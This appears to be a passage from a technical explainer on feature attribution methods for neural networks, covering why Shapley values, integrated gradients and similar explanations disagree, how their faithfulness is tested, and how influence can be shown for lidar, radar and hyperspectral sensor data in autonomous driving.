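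Gradient methods can handle even more inputs. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the integrated gradients formula to attribute a measure of a whole population to each of a million agents. This took about 9 milliseconds on one ordinary processor, compared with about 900 seconds for sampled Shapley values. The measure was a simple formula, so its gradients took almost no time to compute. Each gradient takes far longer for a neural network that processes camera images, but that network also needs only a few hundred of them, whether its input has a thousand numbers or 26 million.

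### What a report of an attribution has to state

All these methods leave choices to the user, and the heat map doesn't show them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* sorts them into five.

| Choice | What it settles | Methods it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What the model receives when a feature is absent | Shapley values |
| Reference | Which input the contributions are measured against | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT |
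| Path | Which inputs lie between the reference and the actual input | Integrated gradients and its variants |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs the program tries, and how often | LIME, occlusion, random masking |
| Conservation rule | How each layer divides the quantity it passes back | LRP, DeepLIFT |

Its checklist for published attributions also covers which model output was explained, what counts as a feature, the number of samples or steps, and the random seeds. Engineers should also state how they turned scores into colours. If a pixel's red value scores +0.4 and its green value −0.4, adding them makes the pixel look irrelevant, while adding their absolute values makes it stand out. In the checklist's sample entry, which is for integrated gradients on an image classifier, the explained output is the score before its conversion to a probability, the features are single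 pixels, and the baseline is a blurred copy of the image. The method follows a straight path in 200 steps, with an error below 1 percent compared with 2,000 steps.

The eight confidences in the sensor example would fail this checklist. A detector built for three sensors can't run without lidar input, so someone has to supply a substitute, such as an empty point cloud or a sweep from another street. The detector might process an empty cloud as an open road, which would raise its confidence that nobody is there, whereas a sweep from another street could contain a different pedestrian. Each substitute can produce different confidences and therefore different Shapley values, even when the arithmetic is correct.

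## Why do explanations of the same decision disagree, and how can they be tested?

An attribution depends on the substitute for missing sensor data and on other choices, so two engineers can explain the same decision without making a mistake and still get different results. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all of them ignored differences in the raw scores, because the methods use different scales. They cared if the top features differed, the order changed, or a feature counted in favour of the output in one explanation and against it in another.

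### How much explanations differ

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on tables, text and photographs. For a neural network that used seven features to classify defendants as having a high or low risk of reoffending, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the two pairs agreed poorly with each other. Some of this disagreement probably arises because the pairs measure different things. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the output is to each feature, while the other two measure how much each feature contributes to it.

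The methods disagreed more on news sentences, where each word was a feature. In most comparisons, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words had the same rank under both methods. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole segments and had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001. The small size of the features may not be the only cause, because integrated gradients measures contribution and SmoothGrad measures sensitivity.

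Later studies also found rough agreement with large exceptions. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), LIME and SHAP (the family of Shapley estimates that includes KernelSHAP) shared eight of their ten most important features for a credit-risk model, but LIME's top feature ranked only eleventh under SHAP. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared two methods on medical sensor channels and found that the methods agreed strongly on which channels mattered most overall but differed substantially on a few.

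Random sampling can also make two explanations differ. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures this by running the same method on the same input with different random seeds and comparing every pair of runs. It counts a change in a score as large only if it exceeds 95 percent of the differences between those runs. This is a sensible first check, because a difference between two methods means little if repeated runs of each method differ by as much.

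### Correlated inputs

Suppose two sensors always give the same reading, so x₁ = x₂ in every recording. The table shows scores for four models when both sensors read 1, relative to a baseline where both read 0.

| Model | Output | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| f = x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| f = 101x₁ − 100x₂ | 1 | 101 | −100 |

No recording can distinguish these models, and each attribution is correct for its own model. If the first sensor fails and reads 0, the outputs become 0, 1, 0.5 and −100, so the attributions describe real differences that haven't affected the outputs yet. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines the same problem in trained models. It applies the same method (SHAP) to models that make the same predictions and shows that their attributions can still differ.

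Correlation can also make explanations of a single model disagree, because there are two common ways to fill in an absent feature. A **marginal** value function takes the replacement from other recordings, whatever the remaining sensors read. A **conditional** one uses only replacements that fit the remaining readings. For the model f = x₁ with an average reading of 0, marginal replacements give Shapley values of 1 and 0. With conditional replacements, either sensor alone determines the output, so both get 0.5, as they do for all four models in the table. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the two definitions agree only when the features are independent.

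An engineer who wants to know whether the vehicle relies on a particular sensor probably needs the marginal version, because the conditional version can give credit to a sensor that the model ignores. The conditional version is better for finding which readings carry the information behind a decision.

The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, use the model

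f = 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄,

where x₃ is either −1 or 1 and x₄ scatters around x₃ with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose x₄ = 1 and the other features are absent. The marginal effect of x₄ is then 2. The conditional effect is 2.76, because a reading of 1 for x₄ makes it likely that x₃ is also 1, and the expected value of x₃ rises from 0 to 0.76.

### Inputs that work together

The term 3x₁x₂ in the same model causes a different disagreement. Let x₁ vary around 0, and let x₂ be −1 or 1 with equal probability, independently of x₁. When both are 1, the term adds 3 to the output. A method that starts with every feature absent and adds x₁ gives x₁ a score of 0, because the unknown x₂ is equally likely to make the effect positive or negative. A method that starts with every feature present and removes x₁, as occlusion does, gives it a score of 3. The Shapley value is 1.5, halfway between the two. Which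 score is right depends on how much of a joint effect one wants to credit to one of its two causes.

Gradients can miss such a joint effect. For f = x₁x₂, the slope for each input equals the value of the other input, so at (0, 0) both slopes are zero. Raising either input alone leaves the output at 0, but raising both to 1 takes it to 1. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 1) detects this change and gives each input a score of 0.5. But it gives the same scores for f = (x₁ + x₂)/2, where each input raises the output on its own. If the inputs were camera and radar evidence for an obstacle, these scores couldn't show whether the vehicle needs both sensors to brake or only adds up their evidence.

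In *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) separate the two cases by applying integrated gradients twice. The score of x₁ is also a function of the inputs, so the method can divide it among them in the same way. For f = x₁x₂, the score of x₁ is x₁x₂/2, which the second step divides equally between x₁ and x₂.

| Model, at (1, 1) | x₁ with itself | x₁ with x₂, both orders | x₂ with itself |
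|---|---|---|---|
| f = x₁x₂ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Each row adds up to the full change in output, and the middle column is zero when each input works by itself. The other columns are harder to interpret. In the product model, for example, x₁ has no effect by itself, but its score with itself is 0.25.

Applying the method a third time gives scores for groups of three. Butler and colleagues tested this by fitting a statistical model to 500 noisy samples from a formula with eight inputs. The formula included products of two and of three inputs, and the scores for pairs and triples correctly identified those groups. But an image divided into fifty segments has 1,225 pairs, so the result contains more information than a heat map and is much harder to read.

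Herbinger and colleagues instead divide the data into regions where the disagreement is small. If one region contains all cases with x₂ = 1 and another all cases with x₂ = −1, the term 3x₁x₂ becomes 3x₁ in the first and −3x₁ in the second, and all three ways of scoring x₁ agree. Such an explanation has the form "when the road is wet, closing speed counts for this much", which people can use if it needs only a few conditions.

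### Black, blurred or noisy baselines

In the previous section, the pixels of a pedestrian's black coat scored zero against a black image. Other baselines give them different scores. Suppose a network's pedestrian score falls by 2 for each unit of brightness at one of these pixels, and brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If the baseline is a blurred copy of the photograph, where the bright pavement has raised the pixel's brightness to 0.4, the pixel scores −2 × (0 − 0.4) = 0.8. If the baseline is a white image, the pixel scores 2.

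The blurred copy is also nearly black in the middle of the coat, so only the coat's edges get high scores. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) connects the choice of baseline to what it means for a feature to be missing. Using a black image as the baseline means treating darkness as the absence of information, which is a poor assumption if the coat is recognisable by its darkness.

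Averaging over many baselines makes the result less dependent on any single one. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) gives more weight in the average to baselines that seem more informative, because black, white, blurred and random images often lead to inconsistent explanations. There may be no single baseline that is best for all networks. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compared twelve baselines. On one measure of quality, uniform random noise was the best for the network EVA-02 but worse than any plain colour for ResNet101.

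### Inputs the model has never seen

Many of these methods run the model on inputs that could never come from a road, such as a street with a grey rectangle in it or a photograph faded halfway to black. In the example with two identical sensors, hiding the first one produces the input (0, 1), which never occurs. The model f = 101x₁ − 100x₂ outputs −100 there, although it matches the other models' predictions on every recording. Training optimizes a model's outputs on realistic data, so its outputs on other inputs are largely accidental.

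Explanations can also be deliberately misleading. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that adversaries can produce arbitrary attribution maps while hardly changing the predictions. A manufacturer could, in principle, train a network to recognise masked images and respond to them harmlessly, so that an auditor who relied on masking would not see how the network behaves on ordinary images.

Conditional replacements avoid most unrealistic inputs, but someone has to produce them. To remove a pedestrian from a photograph, for instance, a second model could paint a plausible stretch of pavement in the same place. The attribution then depends on both models, and an error in the painted pavement can look like an influence of the pedestrian. (Distance data from lidar and radar needs replacements of its own.)

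### A score does not reveal a direction

Other limits would remain even if everyone used the same method and baseline. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves one for methods that are "complete" and "linear", such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

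Two braking models with one input, the closing speed a, show the problem. In model A, the braking score equals a. In model B, the braking score rises from 0 to 1.5 as a goes from 0 to 0.75, then falls to 1 at a = 1. Between a baseline of a = 0 and the actual value of a = 1, both braking scores rise by 1, so any complete method attributes 1 to the closing speed in both models. But at a slightly higher closing speed, model A would brake harder and model B would brake less.

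The theorem extends this to any number of features. It considers two ways a model's output might behave within a small range around one feature's value. For any input, feature, pair of behaviours and score, there are models with each behaviour that give the feature exactly that score. Someone who sees only the score therefore has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing about which behaviour the model has. The proof keeps the model unchanged inside the range and adjusts it outside, where the baseline is, until the feature gets the chosen score.

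This assumes that the baseline includes values outside the small range and that the set of possible models includes these adjusted versions, which need only two linear pieces outside the range. Both assumptions are plausible for a camera network. A black baseline is far from the value of any pixel that isn't very dark, and Bilodeau and colleagues explain that the proof also works for features with many separate levels, such as the 256 levels of an ordinary image. The network designs used for driving can represent two linear pieces. The theorem doesn't apply to a feature that can only be present or absent, such as an image segment that a program either shows or masks.

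However, this result covers everything that a type of network could compute, whereas a vehicle contains one trained network. Scores might still be informative for trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, with ten networks for each. They checked whether the scores could be used to tell if raising a feature slightly would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method was clearly better than guessing on images.

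The image networks were small and the questions concerned single pixels, which rarely matter by themselves, so the result is weaker evidence about whole objects. Its main practical lesson is that an input's contribution to a decision doesn't show how sensitive the decision is to that input. A high contribution score for closing speed doesn't imply that the vehicle would have braked harder at a higher closing speed, although people easily read it that way.

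### Rankings that change with retraining

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by their overall importance in a model. (They cite Bilodeau's theorem as proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, which is a mistake, since integrated gradients has both.) They want a ranking to have three properties:

- **Faithful**: it follows the order of the scores in the model.
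- **Stable**: it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete**: it decides every pair of features, without ties. This is unrelated to scores adding up.

Suppose two training runs produce models that rank the same two features in opposite orders. A complete ranking must put one feature first, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of them. Caraker and colleagues verified their proof of this with the proof checker Lean. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, so what matters in practice is how often retraining reverses the order. They argue that when two correlated features play the same role in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, the chance of a reversal is 50%.

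Their experiments suggest that reversals are common. They trained 50 tree-based models on measurements of breast tumours. Two features describing a tumour's perimeter and area had a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance differed in 48 percent of comparisons between models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, was reversed in only 2 percent because one feature was clearly more important. Of all 435 pairs of features, 37 percent were reversed in more than a tenth of comparisons. This fell to 23 percent when every model used the same test data, so changes in the test data caused some of the instability.

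Neural networks were less stable, with 87 percent of pairs above the same threshold. When Caraker and colleagues kept one network and repeated only the SHAP calculation, the figure was 11 percent, so most of the instability came from differences between networks. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68 percent had at least one correlated pair whose order was this unstable. In a simulation of loan applications, 43 percent of rejected applicants would have received a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the bank used.

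Whether the theorem applies to a vehicle's sensors depends on which features one ranks. Neighbouring pixels usually have almost the same value and serve almost the same purpose, so a ranking of single pixels is probably close to arbitrary. A camera and a lidar may both detect the same pedestrian, but they fail in different conditions and deliver different kinds of data, so the model learns to use them differently. Their order could therefore be quite stable even though they are correlated. In a dataset of real loans, Caraker and colleagues found no pair of features with an unstable order, despite correlations of up to 0.86.

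The need for stability also depends on who is using the explanation. An accident investigator wants to know what the network in one car did, so other networks the manufacturer might have trained are irrelevant. Stability matters more to an engineer who wants to conclude from a ranking that the next version of the car can do without a sensor.

### What can still be reported

For all four models with two identical sensors, the two scores add up to 1. Every complete method must give this total, because its scores sum to f(1, 1) − f(0, 0). Both of these inputs occur in the recordings, so models that give the same outputs on the recordings must also have the same total for the group, however they divide it. The same holds for the pixels of a pedestrian if the baseline is a realistic picture of the same street without the pedestrian. If the baseline is a black rectangle, two models that give the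 same outputs on every real scene may still have different totals.

Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting the total for a group of correlated features and stating that the order within the group is unstable. But a group total doesn't show which sensor's failure would affect the vehicle.

Their other suggestion is to average the scores of several models and to allow ties. If D is the average difference between two features' scores over M models, and s is the standard deviation of that difference, they calculate

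Z = |D| / (s/√M)

and treat the order as unreliable if Z is below 1.96. With five models, an average difference of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, Z is 1.1, so the features should be reported as tied.

Averaging sometimes takes many models to work. With 25 models per average, reversals fell below 1 percent in artificial data, but the perimeter and area of the tumours still swapped order in 30 percent of comparisons. The rate was zero with 50 models per average, but the experiment had only 50 models in total, so these averages were probably all identical. Training even 25 driving networks would be very expensive, and their average would describe the training procedure rather than the network in any one car.

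A range takes less work to produce, since an engineer can calculate it for a single model by repeating the attribution with different baselines and methods. In the example from Herbinger and colleagues, the influence of x₁ would range from 0 to 3. This is less tidy than a Shapley value of 1.5, but its width shows that the effect of x₁ depends on something else.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

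Explanations can differ for good reasons, but they can also be wrong about the model. Tests of faithfulness are meant to detect such errors by measuring how closely an explanation matches what the model computed. The most common test deletes features in order, starting with the one the explanation scored highest, and records the model's output after each step. If the scores are right, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with an empty input and adds the highest-scoring features first, so the output should rise quickly if the scores are right.

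For the detector with a camera, a lidar and a radar from the previous section, the Shapley values rank the lidar first, the camera second and the radar last. Deleting the sensors in that order lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.5, then 0.1, then 0. The area under this curve is 0.35 if the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1. Deleting the radar first, then the lidar and then the camera lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.8, then 0.4, then 0, which gives an area of 0.55. A smaller area is better in this test, so the Shapley order correctly scores higher. Inserting the sensors in the Shapley order gives an area of 0.58. Some researchers combine the two tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, which gives 0.23 here.

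These curves detect a map that highlights irrelevant parts of the image. But they depend only on the order of the scores, so scores of 100, 2 and 1 give the same curve as 0.45, 0.35 and 0.10. A partly deleted image is also unrealistic, so the output may fall because the holes disrupt the network rather than because evidence is missing. The colour used to fill the holes can also change how the methods rank.

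The baseline used to compute the attribution can also change which method scores best. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested a new variant of integrated gradients on 500 photographs, using the difference between insertion and deletion scores, where higher is better.

| Method | All-zero image | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
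| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

With an all-zero image as the baseline, the new method scored more than twice as high as ordinary integrated gradients. With a blurred copy as the baseline, it scored only slightly higher, and with the average colour, the guided variant scored highest. The new method is the least sensitive to the choice of baseline, which is an advantage, but a comparison with only one baseline would have misrepresented its lead.

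### Randomising, retraining and planting causes

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redraws the heat map after each step. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that still looks the same can't be explaining what it learned. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant of the gradient method at the time, failed because its maps hardly changed. They mostly traced edges in the photograph, which also made them look convincing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. The test is good at exposing maps like those from guided backpropagation, but passing it proves little, since a pattern of dots generated from the weights would also pass.

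Retraining after removal addresses the deletion test's problem with unrealistic inputs. The researcher removes the highest-scoring features from all the data, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy drops. Because the new model is trained without those features, their absence no longer distorts its output. But the test can fail badly when features are correlated. If the vehicle's model is f = x₁ and the researcher removes x₁, the new model learns to use the correlated feature x₂ and loses no accuracy. x₁ then appears unimportant, although the original model used nothing else. Krishna and colleagues add that people often need explanations for models they can't access or retrain.

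Researchers can also plant the cause, as Butler and colleagues did with their eight-input formula, and check whether the attribution finds it. *XAI-Units* (2025) builds a benchmark from unit tests, named after the checks programmers run on single pieces of a program. This is the only one of these tests with a known right answer, and it can show which kind of behaviour a method handles badly. However, a trained model may not use the planted cause, so the researcher has to confirm separately that it does. A method that handles eight inputs correctly may also still fail on a camera image.

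A newer approach is to compare explanations across several models that are about equally accurate. One check in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) takes pairs of models whose explanations rank different features first and tests whether the models really differ in their sensitivity to those features. LIME got a perfect score on wine-quality data, but it had ranked the same feature first for all 27 models on practically every input, so there were almost no differences to check. SHAP ranked different features first in 10 to 12 percent of cases, which left more differences to check. A perfect score therefore means little without the number of cases that could have failed.

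### How people choose between explanations

Few practitioners seem to use such tests. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked those who saw a disagreement which one they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67 percent of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient × input in 7 percent. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because an explanation that looks wrong may accurately describe a model that is wrong.

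Fourteen of the participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb to resolve them, five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This could help if it makes the model simpler, since complete, linear methods such as integrated gradients and SHAP agree on a linear model with a fixed baseline. But agreement doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful, because methods with the same weakness can all be wrong. *XALIGN* (2026) instead treats disagreement as information about the model and offers a tool for examining it. The gap between 0 and 3 for x₁ in the earlier example supports this view, because it comes entirely from the interaction with x₂.

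*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that asking which explanation is correct usually has no answer, and amounts to asking which mathematical conditions one prefers. That seems right for a general question such as "what drove the decision?", but more specific questions have answers. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and running the model as many times as needed to answer it.

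They calculate how many runs this takes. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and an engineer wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5 percent can change the output by at least 1 percent. For one feature, their formula gives a 92 percent chance of detecting such an effect with five runs at random values. For ten pixels that vary together, it takes about 20,000 runs, and the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Questions about whole objects can take far fewer runs. To find out whether the vehicle would have braked without the pedestrian, an engineer can run the planner on a realistic version of the scene with the pedestrian removed, and doesn't need an attribution.

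## How can influence be shown for lidar, radar and combined sensors?

Most of the heat maps so far were photographs with colours on top, which is the easiest case. A viewer can recognise a pedestrian in a photograph, so the colours only have to show whether the influential pixels belong to the pedestrian. With other sensors, the viewer first has to find the pedestrian in the data, and some of the data has to be left out so that the rest fits on a screen.

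### Colouring a cloud of points

A lidar sweep is a list of points, and an attribution gives each point a score, so the obvious display colours the points by score. Points in front cover those behind, so the operator would have to choose a viewpoint or keep turning the cloud. A photograph tends to have clear boundaries between objects and background, but *InfoCons* (2025) notes that a cloud of thousands of unordered points typically lacks them.

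The point cloud also thins out with distance. Neighbouring laser pulses separated by an angle α are about r · tan(α) apart at distance r. With 1,080 points per turn, as in nuScenes, α is a third of a degree, so neighbouring points are 6 cm apart at 10 metres and 29 cm apart at 50 metres. Each beam then hits a person half a metre wide eight or nine times at 10 metres, but only once or twice at 50 metres. The gaps also grow vertically, so the total number of points on an object falls with the square of the distance.

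Point clouds have the advantage that a program can hide part of one by deleting points, without a substitute such as a grey patch, because the networks accept clouds of any size. The Lamarr Institute's *An Explainability Method for Point Clouds* describes a version of LIME from 2022 that works this way. It groups the points into clusters whose starting centres are as far apart as possible. Otherwise, the largest clusters would get the highest scores merely because they have the most points.

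### How OccAM works

Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues (2022), in *OccAM's Laser*, presented the first method that scores every lidar point for each object a detector reports. OccAM is a form of random masking and needs no access to the detector's internals. This matters because some detectors sort the points into a grid in a way that gradients can't pass through. The program takes these steps:

1. Divide the space into cubes with sides of 20 cm, and turn and shift this grid at random.
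2. Keep or delete all the points in a cube together, at random.
3. Run the detector on the remaining points.
4. Score how well it still finds each of the original objects.
5. After 3,000 runs, give each point the average score of the runs that included it.

Deleting whole cubes reduces the number of runs, and moving the grid each time means that neighbouring points can still get different scores.

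The score in step 4 is zero if the detector no longer reports an object of the same class that overlaps the original box. Otherwise, it is the new confidence multiplied by one factor each for position, size and direction. For example, suppose the detector now reports a car with a confidence of 0.8 and a size factor of 0.9. The car is 20 cm from its original position, which gives a factor of 0.8, and turned by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), which gives a factor of 0.9. The score is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.52.

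OccAM keeps a larger share of the cubes far from the sensor, because a car 10 metres away fills about four times as many cubes as a car 50 metres away. If it deleted the same share everywhere, the detector might find the near car in every run and the far car in none, and neither result would show which points matter. OccAM sets the share by measuring how the density falls with distance in the dataset. At 25 metres it keeps 15 percent of the cubes, so each point there appears in about 450 of the 3,000 runs. With this adjustment, the average score hardly varied with distance, and one set of runs was enough to explain every object in a scene.

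With PointPillars, a fast detector, those runs took about 50 seconds per scene on a desktop computer. With 300 runs, the important regions were visible after six seconds, though in less detail. Even six seconds is too long for an operator in a moving car, so OccAM is mainly a tool for engineers.

Schinagl and colleagues argue that deleting neighbouring points is realistic because real objects often partly hide each other. But a point cloud that has lost 85 percent of its cubes, in every direction, is unlike any scan of a real road, so the scores may partly reflect how the detector performs on very sparse data.

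### What lidar detectors respond to

PointPillars relied heavily on licence plates, which reflect laser light strongly, and on roof rails and the pillars beside the windows. For pedestrians, the outline of the head and shoulders mattered most in every detector Schinagl and colleagues examined. Deleting the highest-scoring points inside each box made detections deteriorate faster than deleting random ones, which is evidence that the scores are at least roughly faithful.

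The maps also suggested reasons for mistakes. PointPillars classified a dumpster as a car, apparently because the dumpster's upper rear edge resembled roof rails, and it made the same mistake with a trailer that had a licence plate. It also reported some objects in boxes that contained no points, so a display that coloured only the points inside the box would have been empty. The influential points in those cases surrounded a distinctively shaped gap in the ground.

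Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) designed the main successor, FFAM, to avoid random masking. It breaks down the grid of values from a middle layer of the detector into 64 recurring patterns, each of which might correspond to something like a wheel or a car's edge. Places where many patterns are active get a high score. FFAM then multiplies this score by the size of the gradient for one detection and spreads the result over the nearby points.

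| Measure | OccAM, KITTI | FFAM, KITTI | OccAM, Waymo | FFAM, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.286 | 0.071 | 0.562 | 0.095 |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.863 | 0.907 | 0.871 | 0.897 |
| Highest-scoring point is inside the object's box | 95% | 99% | 69% | 98% |

KITTI and Waymo Open are two public driving datasets. Liu and colleagues attribute OccAM's weak results on Waymo to its larger point clouds, which random masks can't sample well. Most of FFAM's improvement seems to come from the gradient, since using the gradient alone gave a deletion area of 0.082 on KITTI. The last row of the table should count for less than the others, because a detector may really rely on points outside the box, as it did with the empty boxes. FFAM needs access to the detector's internals, which an outside investigator may not have.

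Different methods highlight partly different areas of a car as important to a detector. For the detector SECOND on KITTI, OccAM's average map of a car emphasised the roof and front pillars, while FFAM's emphasised the four corners and highlighted the roof mainly for estimating the car's height. A third method, in *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026), applies integrated gradients to lidar and can use the lidar unit's position as the baseline, so that the points move outwards along their own laser beams. Its average maps marked an L-shaped area of the car for SECOND and the left corner for PointPillars.

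Liu and colleagues also averaged the maps of false detections and found that they looked much like those of correct ones. An operator who sees colours on a pedestrian's head and shoulders therefore cannot be sure from the map that the pedestrian exists. Low point density may be a better warning, as false detections had only about a third of the usual density.

### Four axes of radar

Radar measures distance, direction and radial velocity (how fast something approaches or recedes). Newer "4D" radars also measure elevation. *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026) describes one frame in the K-Radar dataset as 64 velocities × 256 distances × 37 elevation angles × 107 directions, or about 64.9 million values. That is two and a half times as many as all the nuScenes sensors produce together, because the nuScenes radars output only processed points.

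A flat picture has two axes, so a display of this data must drop or merge its other two dimensions. Networks often also receive reduced data. The system in that paper keeps only the strongest echo across all elevation angles. *STAR* (2026) averages over the velocities instead, so its network never receives them, and no attribution to the network's input could show that velocity mattered.

*Accuracy- and Real-Time-Aware 4D Radar Preprocessing for Autonomous Driving Perception Systems* (2026) describes the usual alternative of filtering out noise and extracting a point cloud. According to *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2026), radar points are sparser than lidar points and show shapes less completely, but they reach farther and include radial velocity. The operator would see a few dots, perhaps with arrows for velocity. Marking influence with a single colour per dot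 wouldn't show whether the network had used the dot's position or its velocity.

Some networks take several radar maps at once, such as one of an object's overall motion and one of small movements like turning wheels. *Utilizing Explainable AI for improving the Performance of Neural Networks* (2022) notes that such maps can't be stacked like the red, green and blue layers of a photograph. It uses SHAP because SHAP produces a separate attribution for each map, so the viewer has several pictures to compare.

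The best-documented radar case involves aerial images of military vehicles. Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes that a moving antenna receives into a grainy image, and the MSTAR dataset from the 1990s contains such images of ten types of vehicle. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) divided each image into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding ground, and used exact Shapley values to measure each part's influence on the classification. Eight networks classified 93 to 98 percent of the test images correctly, but the ground accounted for 27 to 50 percent of the influence. In the most accurate network, the ground accounted for 50 percent and the vehicle for only 27 percent.

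The ground should contain no information about the type of vehicle, but the training and test images came from similar scenes. Each type therefore had about the same contrast with its surroundings in both sets, and the networks could use that contrast to identify it. When Li and colleagues randomised the contrast, the ground's share of the influence fell, but the larger networks still relied on the ground's texture.

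Experiments without Shapley values also suggest that networks rely on the ground around a vehicle to identify it. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) cites a network that learned from the ground alone and was right more than 40 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the ten vehicle types. It also cites a classifier whose accuracy fell from 98 to 33 percent when researchers removed the ground. The unnatural blank area could have caused part of that fall, but this objection doesn't apply to the network that learned from the ground alone. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) presents a method that trains networks to give the same answer when the ground changes. It lowered the ground's share by an average of 25 percentage points, to below 10 percent in every network.

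In this case, three percentages were probably more useful than a heat map, because few people can recognise a vehicle in such an image.

*Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) describes a program that checks a network's output instead of tracing it back to the input. The program takes the network's estimate of a vehicle's position, size and heading, calculates the radar echoes that such a vehicle should produce, and measures how much they differ from the real ones. Using this difference to correct the heading improved its accuracy by about 19 percent on 1,192 real frames. The comparison can't explain why the network got a heading wrong, but a person could check it by eye if a display drew both sets of echoes in one picture.

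### Hundreds of colours

A hyperspectral camera records hundreds of narrow wavelength bands instead of three colours. A screen can show three of these bands at a time. An attribution has a score for every pixel in every band, so an operator with a 200-band camera would have 200 heat maps to look through.

The usual solution is to average each band's scores over the image and plot the averages as a single curve across the wavelengths. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) warns that the average can hide a band that is decisive in one small region. For example, a band that scores 0.9 on 1 percent of the pixels and zero elsewhere averages 0.009, so it would rank below a band that scores 0.02 everywhere, even if that 1 percent contained the only object of interest.

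*Explainability-Driven Dimensionality Reduction for Hyperspectral Imaging* (2025) compares the 30 bands that relevance propagation, SHAP and RISE each rank highest. For one network and an urban scene, the most frequent choices were near 0.53 and 0.72 micrometres with relevance propagation, 0.51 and 0.68 with SHAP, and 0.53 and 0.68 with RISE. These nearby peaks are better evidence that the methods agree than the finding the paper emphasises, which is that all three concentrated on the range from 0.43 to 0.84 micrometres. The camera recorded only from about 0.43 to 0.86, so almost any selection of bands would fall within that range.

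Even close agreement wouldn't show that a sensor needs those bands. Tahiliani, Mathur and Agrawal (2026) tested this in *Illusion of Explainability* on a network that identifies crops from a series of ten-band satellite images. They ranked the bands with two Shapley-based methods and occlusion. The rankings looked plausible and faithful but didn't reliably identify the bands that gave a retrained network better results.

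The likely reason is that the bands are redundant. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten bands, and Tahiliani and colleagues calculated an effective dimension between 1.35 and 2.62 for every one of them. If a network loses one band, it can get nearly the same information from another. This problem of correlated inputs matters most to someone who wants to buy a cheaper camera with fewer bands. A ranking can still correctly describe which bands the existing network uses.

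### Long recordings

Many industrial sensors record one quantity over a long time. A vibration sensor that takes 20,000 readings a second produces 1.2 million a minute. On a screen 3,840 pixels wide, each pixel column of a one-minute chart covers more than 300 readings, so the operator would see a solid band with some coloured stretches. It takes experience to know whether a coloured stretch looks normal. The network may also have responded to a frequency, which is a property of many readings and has no single place on the chart.

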